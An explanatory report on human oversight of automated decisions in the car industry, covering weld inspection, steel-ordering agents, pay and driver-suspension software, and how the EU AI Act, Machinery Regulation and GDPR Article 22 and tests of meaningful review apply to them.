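# Human oversight of automated decisions in industrial and automotive supply chains

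## Which decisions are automated, and how can a person oversee them?

Human oversight of automated decisions means the arrangements that let people understand, check, change or stop what software decides. In the car industry, software passes or rejects welds, sets the size of steel orders, scores suppliers, fills shifts and assigns trips to drivers. Any such choice counts as an automated decision, whether it takes effect at once or only after a person approves it. Driving decisions, such as automatic braking, belong to a separate field with its own safety rules.

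Automated decisions do not require artificial intelligence (AI). *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy supervisor for EU institutions, also counts systems with fixed, pre-programmed rules as automated decision-making. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How quality control in vehicle manufacturing is changing* describes one at Opel's plant in Rüsselsheim. Just before the body and chassis are joined, a small robot arm holds a camera to set points on each car body, and ordinary image processing checks contrast and edges for signs of faults. A safety-relevant fault stops the line automatically.

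### From the steel mill to the driver

A car reaches its user through a chain of companies. Steel mills and other raw-material suppliers sell to parts makers. Parts makers that supply the carmaker directly are called tier-one suppliers, and the firms that supply them are tier two. The carmaker, also called the original equipment manufacturer (OEM), assembles and sells the finished vehicle. Some vehicles then go to mobility services such as ride-hailing platforms and rental fleets.

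Goods move along this chain towards the user, and orders move the other way. The carmaker sends its tier-one supplier a forecast and later a firm delivery schedule, and the supplier uses these to work out how much steel to buy. Every order has a lead time, the gap between placing it and receiving the goods. Companies hold some buffer stock to cover the gap, but stock costs money, so they keep it low and depend on the forecast being roughly right.

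According to a National Law Review article on AI in car plants in 2026, earlier systems made recommendations to people, but newer AI agents can place purchase orders themselves. These agents are systems that carry out several steps with little or no approval in between.

The decisions fall into four groups, which differ in speed, how easily someone can undo them, and who bears the consequences when they go wrong.

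| Group | One decision | Speed | Can someone undo it? | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts and machines | Software passes or flags a spot weld | A fraction of a second | A person can recheck a flagged weld; a bad weld that passes disappears under paint and trim | The plant for a false alarm; the carmaker, and possibly the car's occupants, for a miss |
| Forecasts, orders and suppliers | A forecasting agent cuts a steel order | Minutes to decide, weeks to take effect | Yes, until the mill's cut-off date; after that, at a price | The supplier first, then perhaps the carmaker |
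| Workers | Software sets an employee's pay rise | Seconds to calculate, perhaps once a year | Yes, with back pay, if someone notices | The employee |
| Drivers | A platform's software suspends an account on a suspicion of fraud | Immediate | The platform can reopen the account, but the missed trips are gone | The driver |

A company has more reason to check automated decisions when it bears the cost of mistakes. A supplier that cuts its steel order by mistake loses money itself, so it has a commercial reason to double-check. A platform that suspends an honest driver loses a few trips, which other drivers will probably cover, while the driver loses the day's income. If the platform considered only its own costs, it would review fewer suspensions than its drivers would want.

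### One steel order under three modes

The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name the three usual modes of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision, or each decision of a defined kind, before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and for what purpose to use the system.

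Suppose a tier-one supplier of seat frames buys 500 tonnes of steel a month under a contract that requires it to buy at least 450. When one week of the carmaker's delivery schedule fails to load, the forecasting software treats the gap as a fall in demand and cuts next month's order by a quarter, to 375 tonnes.

With a human in the loop, the software only drafts the order, and a buyer must approve it before it goes to the mill. A buyer who compares the draft with the carmaker's schedule will see the empty week and change the figure back to 500. If the buyer is off sick and has no deputy, no order goes out, which becomes a risk as the mill's deadline approaches.

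With a human on the loop, the software sends the order for 375 tonnes itself. A planner watches the day's orders on a screen and can cancel any of them until the mill's cut-off, say two days later. If the planner spots the error by then, they can correct it with a phone call; otherwise the order stays at the reduced amount.

Under human-in-command alone, nobody looks at this order. Months ago, managers allowed the software to buy steel for certain parts and within certain limits, and they can withdraw that permission. They will probably learn of the mistake from the monthly figures. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article in the legal newsletter In Principle, makes the same distinction using the example of pay. People in command of a system that awards salary rises would check that the overall results meet a set level of parity, without examining individual awards.

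The National Law Review article describes a similar hypothetical case and names three possible costs. In the seat-frame example, the supplier has ordered 75 tonnes less than its contract minimum, so it faces a dispute with the mill. It is also 125 tonnes short of what it needs, so it must pay for express freight. If the frames still arrive late, the carmaker may charge penalties.

A company can combine the modes, and usually it probably should. Managers might let the software change steel orders by up to 10 per cent while a planner monitors it, and have it send larger changes to a buyer. This is called exception handling, where only unusual, uncertain or costly cases go to a person. The cut of a quarter would then go to the buyer, but an order mistakenly cut by 9 per cent, or 45 tonnes, would go out unless the planner noticed the error.

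Writers do not all define the modes of oversight in the same way. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) applies "in the loop" to any setup that actively integrates people into the system's operating cycle, which is a looser definition than requiring a person to approve each decision. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) illustrate human-in-command with a researcher who reviews a system's safety predictions in a clinical trial and approves, changes or rejects its recommendations, which most people would call human-in-the-loop. A draft European standard, listed on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, is meant to supply common terminology, but companies have their own definitions. An outsider therefore learns little from the name of a mode without also knowing what the person can do and at what point.

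### Four moments at which a person can act

People can shape an automated decision while they design the system, just before it acts, while the action is under way, and afterwards.

At the design stage, designers choose the data, the limits and the cases that the software must hand over to a person. The 10 per cent cap on steel orders is one such limit. Another would be a rule that blocks every order when a week of the schedule is missing, which would have prevented the whole episode without anyone watching. But designers guard only against the faults they have thought of. They may also expect the software to flag unusual cases, but the EDPS warns against relying on this, because a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed unless someone has built in a way to pass the case to a person.

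When orders need approval before they are placed, a specific buyer reviews each one while correcting it has no consequence other than delay. The drawback is that every order in the category has to wait, including the great majority that are fine.

Intervening during an action is harder than intervening beforehand, because the mill already has the order. Somebody has to notice the problem while there is still time to stop the action. That time is two days for the steel order, but for a machine it may be only the second or two it takes to reach a stop button.

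Reviewing a decision afterwards can find the cause, so that the same gap in the data does not cut next month's order as well, but it cannot recover the money spent on freight. Reviewers can also see patterns across orders. A year of low orders for one carmaker's parts looks like a fault, even though any one of them could be taken for a quiet month. For workers and drivers, a later review can restore pay or reopen an account, but it comes too late for rent that fell due in the meantime.

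Human-in-the-loop oversight depends on a person's approval, human-on-the-loop oversight depends on a person's intervention, and human-in-command oversight happens mostly at the design stage and in later review. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the system's output takes effect. Its paper is mostly about decisions on individuals, such as benefit claims and job applications. The argument is persuasive for those decisions and should also hold for suspending a driver. It applies much less well to a body shop, where there are so many decisions and so little time that a person has almost no chance to act.

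### What speed and volume rule out

A spot weld joins two metal sheets at a single point by pressing them together and running a current through them. Audi says the body of one A6 has around 5,300 spot welds. In 2023, when Audi began to extend AI inspection beyond its pilot project, it said the system at its Neckarsulm plant analysed around 1.5 million spot welds on 300 vehicles in each shift.

Before the AI system, staff tested random samples of welds with ultrasound. Now the software assesses the welds and employees concentrate on possible anomalies. Having a person approve every weld was never realistic, because the plant makes about 52 welds a second over an eight-hour shift. If each approval took five seconds, one shift's welds would take some 2,080 hours of work, or 260 people doing nothing else.

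The number of anomalies inspectors receive depends on a threshold that somebody set in advance, so that design choice determines how much oversight is possible. If the software flags one weld in 10,000, an inspector receives 150 a shift, roughly one every three minutes, and can look at each properly. At one in 1,000, the inspector receives 1,500 a shift, or one every 19 seconds, and the plant needs more inspectors or the inspections will get worse. Both rates are illustrations, not Audi's figures.

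Negotiating a contract with a new steel supplier, by contrast, takes weeks, and the contract may run for years. An extra day for a manager to read it makes little difference, so speed is not a good reason to let software sign it alone.

Human approval can be ineffective when there are too many decisions to review, even if none of them is urgent. If four buyers must approve 2,000 purchase order lines in an eight-hour day, a human is formally in the loop for every line, but each buyer has just under a minute per line, without a break.

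One common answer is to choose the mode of oversight by risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve human-in-the-loop for high- and medium-risk uses and human-on-the-loop for low-risk ones, though they concede that review causes delay when time is short. The Opel station shows why risk alone is not enough to decide. Dangerous faults there stop the line without anyone's approval, while lesser deviations go into the vehicle's record so that people can rework them later. This is sensible because a needless stop loses some minutes of production, whereas waiting for a supervisor could let an unsafe body move on to the next station. The choice depends on whether waiting would do more harm than acting wrongly. When the automatic action is the cautious one, it is often better to let the system act. The plant can still leave the restart to a person.

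Spain's AI supervisory agency also accepts this limit, writing in its guide to human oversight that intervening in every decision cycle is in many cases neither possible nor desirable (AESIA, 2025). It adds that, other things being equal, the less a person can oversee a system, the more verification and governance it needs. For weld inspection, that would mean testing the software more rigorously before it goes live and continuing to sample the welds it passes.

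### Advice, and decisions that take effect by default

Automated systems differ in what happens if nobody responds. Some only advise. For example, a maintenance system reports that a bearing is wearing out, and nothing happens until a technician acts. Others make decisions that take effect unless someone objects.

Audi's body shop in Neckarsulm uses software to find weld spatter, small drops of metal that stick to the underbody, and mark each spot with light. In January 2026 Audi announced that a robot arm had taken over the grinding, so the software's output now sets off the repair directly. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *AI Quality Vision* describes the robots as working with "no human in the loop". In the paint shop, by contrast, Audi has been piloting a system that detects anomalies in the process and informs experts, who decide what to do. Later versions are supposed to recommend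 the remedy too, but that would still be advice.

A less obvious example is the software at Volkswagen's plant in Palmela, which uses production data to send each finished car on a longer or shorter test drive, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. Sending a car on the shorter drive is enough to reduce its testing, and if that choice is wrong, there may be no sign of it that day.

An approval screen can make an automatic action look like a recommendation. Suppose the steel order appears in the buyer's queue with a button marked "approve", and the software sends it at noon on Thursday if the buyer has not responded. The buyer appears to be a human in the loop, whose approval is required, but is actually a human on the loop, because the order goes out unless the buyer stops it. If the buyer takes Thursday off without responding, the software still sends the order.

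Advice can also turn into a decision without any change to the software. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for people who serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise fully automated process. The EDPS gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the score.

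People may often agree with a system because its advice is good, so frequent agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. The EDPS nevertheless recommends that companies treat a system as if it acted on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and arrange oversight to match. For the seat-frame supplier, that would mean installing the cap on order changes and the check for missing data even though a buyer approves every order.

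## What human oversight does the law require?

The European Union probably has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, but companies do not have to follow most of them yet, and the rules leave out much of what a car factory automates. They are part of the AI Act of 2024 and apply only to high-risk systems, which are AI systems in categories that lawmakers consider capable of seriously harming health, safety or fundamental rights. In July 2026 an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

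The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 sets out what providers must build, and Article 26 sets out what deployers must do. A parts maker that buys software to recommend pay rises is a deployer. If it had written the software itself, it would also be the provider.

### Article 14, ability by ability

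Suppose the seat-frame supplier buys such software. It uses hourly output, absences and shift records to recommend a pay rise for each of 400 employees, and a personnel manager oversees it. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists five things the provider must enable her to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The manager must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. Suppose a welding robot broke down for two weeks in March, so the night shift finished fewer frames. If the provider has explained that the software counts frames and has no data on breakdowns, the manager can see why the whole shift scored badly and correct for it. Without that explanation, she might conclude that all thirty people on the shift had worked less hard that month.

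She must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Someone can be aware of a bias without being able to resist it, yet a provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper from 2025, discusses how hard this duty is to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on providers for not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The pay example supports that criticism. If the manager has four hours for 400 recommendations, she has 36 seconds for each and will accept nearly all of them. Her employer set that deadline, so the provider cannot change it through what it shows on the screen.

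Interpreting the output correctly is a separate ability. A score of 62 could mean that a welder reached 62 per cent of a production target, which is poor, or outperformed 62 per cent of colleagues, which is fairly good. The provider has to make clear which meaning applies.

The manager must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A system whose screen let her change only each department's total budget would probably fail this requirement, because she could not correct one welder's pay rise.

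Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or stop the system, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For pay software, that might mean everyone keeps their present pay while the overseer investigates. Cutting the power to a robot arm holding a car door could drop the door on someone, so the designer has to work out what a safe stop is.

None of this requires a person to approve every decision. Only for remote biometric identification does the Act require two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A human-on-the-loop arrangement could therefore comply, as long as the manager can catch and reverse a wrong pay rise. Human-in-command oversight alone would probably fall short, because Article 14 requires that people can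 oversee the system effectively while it is in use and control its individual outputs.

### What Article 26 adds for the company that uses the system

*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A payroll clerk who knows the software well but needs a director's signature to change any recommendation lacks the authority. A manager who has full authority but only 36 seconds per case arguably lacks the support.

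Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, but they may organise their own staff and resources. The Act sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per person. How much oversight a worker gets will therefore depend on the provider's instructions, the employer's staffing and, eventually, how regulators and courts judge whether a review is real.

Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), which represents more than 650 manufacturers and suppliers, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its July 2023 position paper on the draft law, that its members already labelled production machines to tell employees about AI. A label on a press is useful to its operator, but a welder would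 not learn from it that the personnel office is using software to score him.

The AI Act allows member states to have laws that are more favourable to workers than the Act. This provision appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text.

### Which of the four groups count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Or its use may be listed in Annex III.

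The legal news site Mondaq lists eight areas covered by Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Forecasting, purchasing and the scoring of supplier companies are not among them. The software that wrongly cut the steel order is therefore not high-risk, even though its mistake could stop a carmaker's assembly line.

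Decisions about workers are the main group the Act covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for employment, management of workers and access to self-employment. Annex III specifies recruitment, promotion, dismissal and other terms of the working relationship, the monitoring and evaluation of performance, and the allocation of tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits. The Act covers software used to decide pay rises and planners that give the best shifts to the fastest workers, but probably not planners that fill shifts purely by who is free.

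The same distinction applies to drivers. Software that decides whether to suspend a driver's account should count as high-risk, whether the driver is an employee or self-employed, because a suspension interrupts their work. Software that sends a trip to the nearest car probably does not count as high-risk, unless it also considers how often the driver refused earlier trips. Platforms have further duties under the EU's separate Platform Work Directive.

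Companies cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a manager take the final decision. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect classification under the EU Commission's draft guidelines because it does not change what the system is for. Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that employers' tools may be high-risk if they materially influence employment decisions, even when a human decides.

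The law makes a narrow exception for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. Software that only turns handwritten timesheets into a table might qualify, although its provider must still document why and register the system. But Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that systems that profile people cannot qualify, and scoring a worker's performance is profiling.

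For parts and machines, the oversight the law requires depends on whether the AI counts as a "safety component", a term the amendment narrowed. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. AI that companies use only for "non-safety related aspects" of quality control, automation or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

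A camera that looks for scratches in the paint therefore falls outside the Act's oversight rules. The exclusion for quality control may not cover weld inspection, because a missed bad weld could injure someone in a crash. But the inspection software stays in the plant, so it is hardly a component of the car. Even if an authority treated it as one, Article 14 would not directly apply, because cars fall under a separate regime. Audi's weld inspection is therefore most likely outside the oversight rules too.

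| Group | Decision | Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Parts and machines | A camera flags a scratch in the paint | No |
| Parts and machines | Software passes a spot weld | Most likely not |
| Parts and machines | AI stops a forklift before it hits a person | Not directly; the Machinery Regulation is to take over the design requirements |
| Forecasts, orders and suppliers | An agent cuts a steel order or scores a supplier company | No |
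| Workers | Software recommends a pay rise | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Drivers | Software suspends an account | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |

A company's own risk assessment might produce a different list, with the steel order near the top. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, and leaves companies to manage their own commercial losses. One light duty applies to all AI, including forecasting tools: providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use a system, though since the amendment they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

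### Why cars are treated separately

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, an authority must confirm that it meets the vehicle rules, a step called type approval. The AI Act lists the type-approval laws in Section B of Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The EU expects the Section B laws to include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but gives no date.

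This separate treatment depends on the product, so it covers a car's automatic brakes but not the software the carmaker uses to score its employees. That software falls under Annex III, as it would for any other employer.

The VDA supported the separate treatment in 2023, though it warned that carrying the Act's requirements over into vehicle law would take considerable resources. It also objected to Article 14 itself, arguing that people cannot always monitor an AI system because they cannot always follow how it reaches a decision. It said oversight could cause serious accidents if "effectively overseen" meant that a person had to be able to interfere with an emergency brake. It also found it unclear whether oversight required a person to watch the system or whether a warning lamp would be enough. The VDA wanted Article 14 limited to basic requirements, with exceptions for particular sectors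 or uses.

In the VDA's emergency brake example, a driver who had to approve the braking would do so too late. This is an argument against human-in-the-loop oversight, which the final Article 14 does not require. The VDA's examples are also about driving, and it acknowledges in its paper that the draft already excluded vehicle type approval. In a factory, its point about speed applies to emergency stops but not to a pay decision, which a manager has days or weeks to reverse.

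### What changed in 2026

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The technical standards providers needed to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Commission first proposed that the countdown to the duties begin only once it had confirmed that the standards were ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both Parliament and the Council of member states rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

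Even after the new dates, many systems will be exempt for a while. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and a system counts as already on the market if the provider sold the first unit of that type and model before then. If a provider sells its first copy of the pay software in November 2027, the seat-frame supplier could buy the same version in 2029, and neither company would have duties under Articles 14 and 26. Software rarely stays unchanged for two years, so the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

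The amendment's most disputed change moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly, to Section B, which also covers cars. In exchange, the Commission must use delegated acts to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Delegated acts are detailed rules that the Commission adopts and that Parliament or the Council can block.

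These rules must reflect "the relevant requirements" of the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14, and of four other articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Under the adopted text, the rules "shall apply by" 2 August 2028, though Cuatrecasas gives that date as the deadline for adopting them. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can take two more, so the Commission has to finish in the spring of 2028.

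Article 26 is missing from the list. The builder of an AI-controlled forklift will therefore have to design it so that someone can oversee it, but the AI Act will not require the factory using it to appoint a competent, trained and authorised overseer, or to inform workers beforehand. EU workplace-safety law still requires employers to train people on their equipment, which partly makes up for the missing duties. But a worker can know how to drive the forklift and still have no authority to take it out of service when its sensors seem unreliable.

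### What the Machinery Regulation already requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, a correction of the original date, and well before the AI rules for machines apply.

The EU Machinery Regulation has a separate requirement for autonomous mobile machinery, such as the driverless carts that take parts from the warehouse to the assembly line. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine, or move it to a safe position, and must receive a warning when a dangerous situation is developing. The supervisor must also be able to see the area where the machine moves, directly or on a screen. This is human-on-the-loop oversight,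 and the requirement is more concrete than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act.

Machines whose behaviour changes as they learn must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time so that they remain safe. They must record data on how their safety software reached its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The manufacturer keeps these records to prove to an authority, on request, that the machine conforms, not for injured workers or safety representatives to consult.

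### Double regulation, or a gap in worker safety?

Industry argued that its products should be taken out of the Act because they already have strict safety laws, and a second layer would duplicate work and add cost. A manufacturer might, for example, have to document the same risk in two formats. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that Parliament wanted to exempt every regulated product sector on these grounds. Most member states were unsympathetic, but Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, personally lobbied for the exemption, and France and Italy came to support Germany's position. In the end, only machinery, one of twelve sectors, left the directly applicable regime. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standard-setting, reports that the machinery change was presented at short notice and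 remained contentious for a long time.

The VDA had made a similar complaint about double regulation in 2023. Its clearest example was cybersecurity, where a United Nations vehicle regulation already imposes extensive requirements. The complaint is fair for cybersecurity, but it does not show that anyone had to provide human oversight twice.

There is also a good reply to the general argument. The Act already allowed manufacturers to combine its risk and quality checks with those they carry out under product law. The European Union points this out in the amendment itself, while conceding that the Act and the Machinery Regulation "might" overlap. For sectors still covered by the Act, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where an existing law gives equal protection, so that part of the Act can stop applying. The same method could have dealt with overlaps for machinery while keeping the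 Act's rules where there was no overlap.

An article for the European Trade Union Confederation on the debate site Social Europe warns of a danger to workers, using the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and only the driver's reaction prevents an accident. Nobody can establish afterwards what went wrong, because there is no record. The article says that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as data quality and bias, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will carry them over. Until then, manufacturers can rely on the technical standards written for the AI Act, but the confederation argues that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

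The high-risk duties for machines had never started to apply when machinery was removed from the Act. They were due in August 2027, and the amendment postponed them by a year for every regulated product, so workers would have waited until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in the Act. The article calls the period until then a "two-year limbo", which overstates the effect of the removal. The Machinery Regulation's own, narrower rules on supervision and records will also apply from January 2027.

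The unions have a stronger case about what happens after that. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's requirements do not come back into effect for machines, and if it writes weak rules, the weak rules apply. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, likewise notes that lawmakers say they want to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. The confederation also fears that the definition of "safety component" will be narrowed further. The present definition clearly includes the forklift's brake, whose purpose is to avoid hitting people.

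### Data protection law covers people, not companies

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has since 2018 given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

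A driver can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR if software suspends them for suspected fraud without anyone reviewing the case, and so can an employee if software alone sets their pay. If a manager actually makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, because the decision is not solely automated. This gives companies a reason to appoint a nominal reviewer, so the protection depends on how good the test is for whether a review is real. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a system remains high-risk even when a manager is involved.

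The GDPR protects individuals. If a carmaker's software lowers the score of the seat-frame supplier and stops sending it orders, the supplier has no right to human review under Article 22, because it is a company. The decision may harm its owner and 400 employees, but it is not about them as individuals. A self-employed haulier with one lorry is in a better position, since data about the business is also data about a person. Other suppliers have to rely on their contract, competition law, or the carmaker's interest in keeping them.

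The 2026 amendment did not change Article 22. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR, one of which would let a company rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier to suspend drivers automatically, though they could still ask for a person to intervene afterwards. Caroli wrote in May 2026 that the GDPR proposal had no imminent deadline and would move more slowly than the AI amendment.

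### The United States, China and Japan

The United States has no general federal law requiring factories to have a person oversee automated decisions. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to guard dangerous machinery and to isolate machines from power before servicing them, but it has no standard specifically for robots. Some states regulate software that makes decisions about employees.

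China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and they can refuse such a decision if software alone made it. Since 2022, platforms that use algorithms to assign work must also protect workers' pay, hours and rest. Neither rule covers automated purchasing decisions, such as an order for steel.

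Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and sets no penalties, and the government's AI guidelines for business are voluntary. The country's binding rules for factories are older safety rules, which require employers to fence off industrial robots or otherwise prevent dangerous contact with them.

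## What makes human oversight meaningful?

Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has a realistic chance of noticing and changing a wrong decision. If the reviewer has little or no such chance, the oversight is only nominal. EU law requires human involvement in some decisions but doesn't specify exactly when that involvement is meaningful, so regulators, judges and researchers have proposed their own tests.

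Suppose a carmaker's purchasing software scores suppliers for risk each month and recommends that the carmaker stop ordering from the worst ones. This month it recommends blocking 240 suppliers. One buyer must confirm or reject every recommendation in her eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes per supplier if she takes no breaks. The list includes the seat-frame supplier, which the software marked down because it counted three on-time deliveries as late. The carmaker's own warehouse had moved the delivery slots, and nobody had entered the new dates.

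### Judging the reviewer or judging the results

Europe's data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines on automated decisions that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review must be more than a "token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). A review that fails this test does not take the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023, Amsterdam's appeal court considered whether human review of decisions about Uber and Ola drivers met a similar standard.

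The buyer meets most of these criteria. She may reject any recommendation, and she has bought car parts for ten years. Under the guidelines, a reviewer should also consider all the relevant data, which she can hardly do in two minutes, but they set no minimum time. A company could therefore appoint a senior, well-qualified reviewer without giving her enough time to do the job.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a figure and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

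Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two parts of the ruling's reasoning. The first is that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The second is that treating the score only as preparation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency that could explain it would not have made a decision.

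By the same reasoning, a firm that sells risk scores on hauliers may be making the decision if carmakers drop nearly every haulier who scores badly. The ruling, like Article 22 itself, directly helps only hauliers who trade as individuals. It also concerned a score that one company passed to another. A court has less need for this argument when the software and the reviewer belong to the same company, because it can examine the reviewer's decision directly.

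Any company can still ask the court's question about how often its own reviewers follow the score, but careful and careless reviewers can have similar rates. Suppose 12 of the 240 recommended blocks are wrong. A buyer who confirms everything agrees with the software 100 per cent of the time, while a buyer who rejects only those 12 agrees 95 per cent of the time. The EDPS reports that an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That figure alone does not show how carefully the officers checked the recommendations.

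The two buyers differ only in what they do with the 12 wrong cases, so a manager needs to know which cases are wrong to tell the buyers apart. In X-ray security screening, software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and shows the screener which ones they found and which they missed. The EDPS suggests using the same method to keep reviewers of automated decisions alert. A purchasing manager could add a few old cases with known errors to the buyer's list and count how many of them she rejects.

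### Twelve flawed assumptions

The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is stricter than the guidelines' test, because it rules out oversight by a competent reviewer with full authority who never improves a decision. The EDPS paper, which is not offered as an interpretation of the law, describes twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed. Several involve formal powers that the people who hold them cannot use.

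In Poland, for example, public employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, went wrong because of management targets. From 2016 to 2019, it compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported, and any mismatch could produce a debt notice. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but management set targets for how many went out, so many employees passed them without a proper review. According to the EDPS, the employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory. More training would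 not have solved the problem, because they were doing what their managers rewarded.

A clear explanation can make a system's wrong output more convincing, so explanations don't always improve oversight. For example, a buyer's software might give a seat-frame supplier a low score because it has the wrong delivery dates. If the screen gives the reason as "three late deliveries in March", the score looks well founded. The explanation accurately describes how the software reached the score, but it repeats the wrong dates. The buyer needs the warehouse's own record to check them.

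### Four conditions, and where they fail

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

- **Causal power** means being able to make a relevant difference. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so would a "keep supplier" button whose effect disappeared when the software recalculated overnight.
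- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. The knowledge does not have to be perfect.
- **Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, may lack it. By the 180th supplier, the buyer may lack it too.
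- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due weight. A buyer whose bonus depends on cutting the number of suppliers has a reason to confirm a doubtful block.

Because every condition is necessary, a company cannot make up for a missing one by strengthening another. Each is also a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues accept that this leaves their definition vague, but argue that a stricter one would not fit every use.

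They also compare their conditions with Article 14 of the AI Act. Its list of abilities covers power and knowledge fairly well but includes little about intentions. Article 14 also requires that the overseer can interpret the system's output, but it doesn't mention the input. This omission matters for the seat-frame supplier, whose problem is an input error. The buyer could understand exactly what a risk score means and still block the supplier.

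An overseer's self-control depends partly on how the employer designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and research into work design, connects self-control with autonomy and a stimulating task, neither of which a worker gets from confirming 240 near-identical screens.

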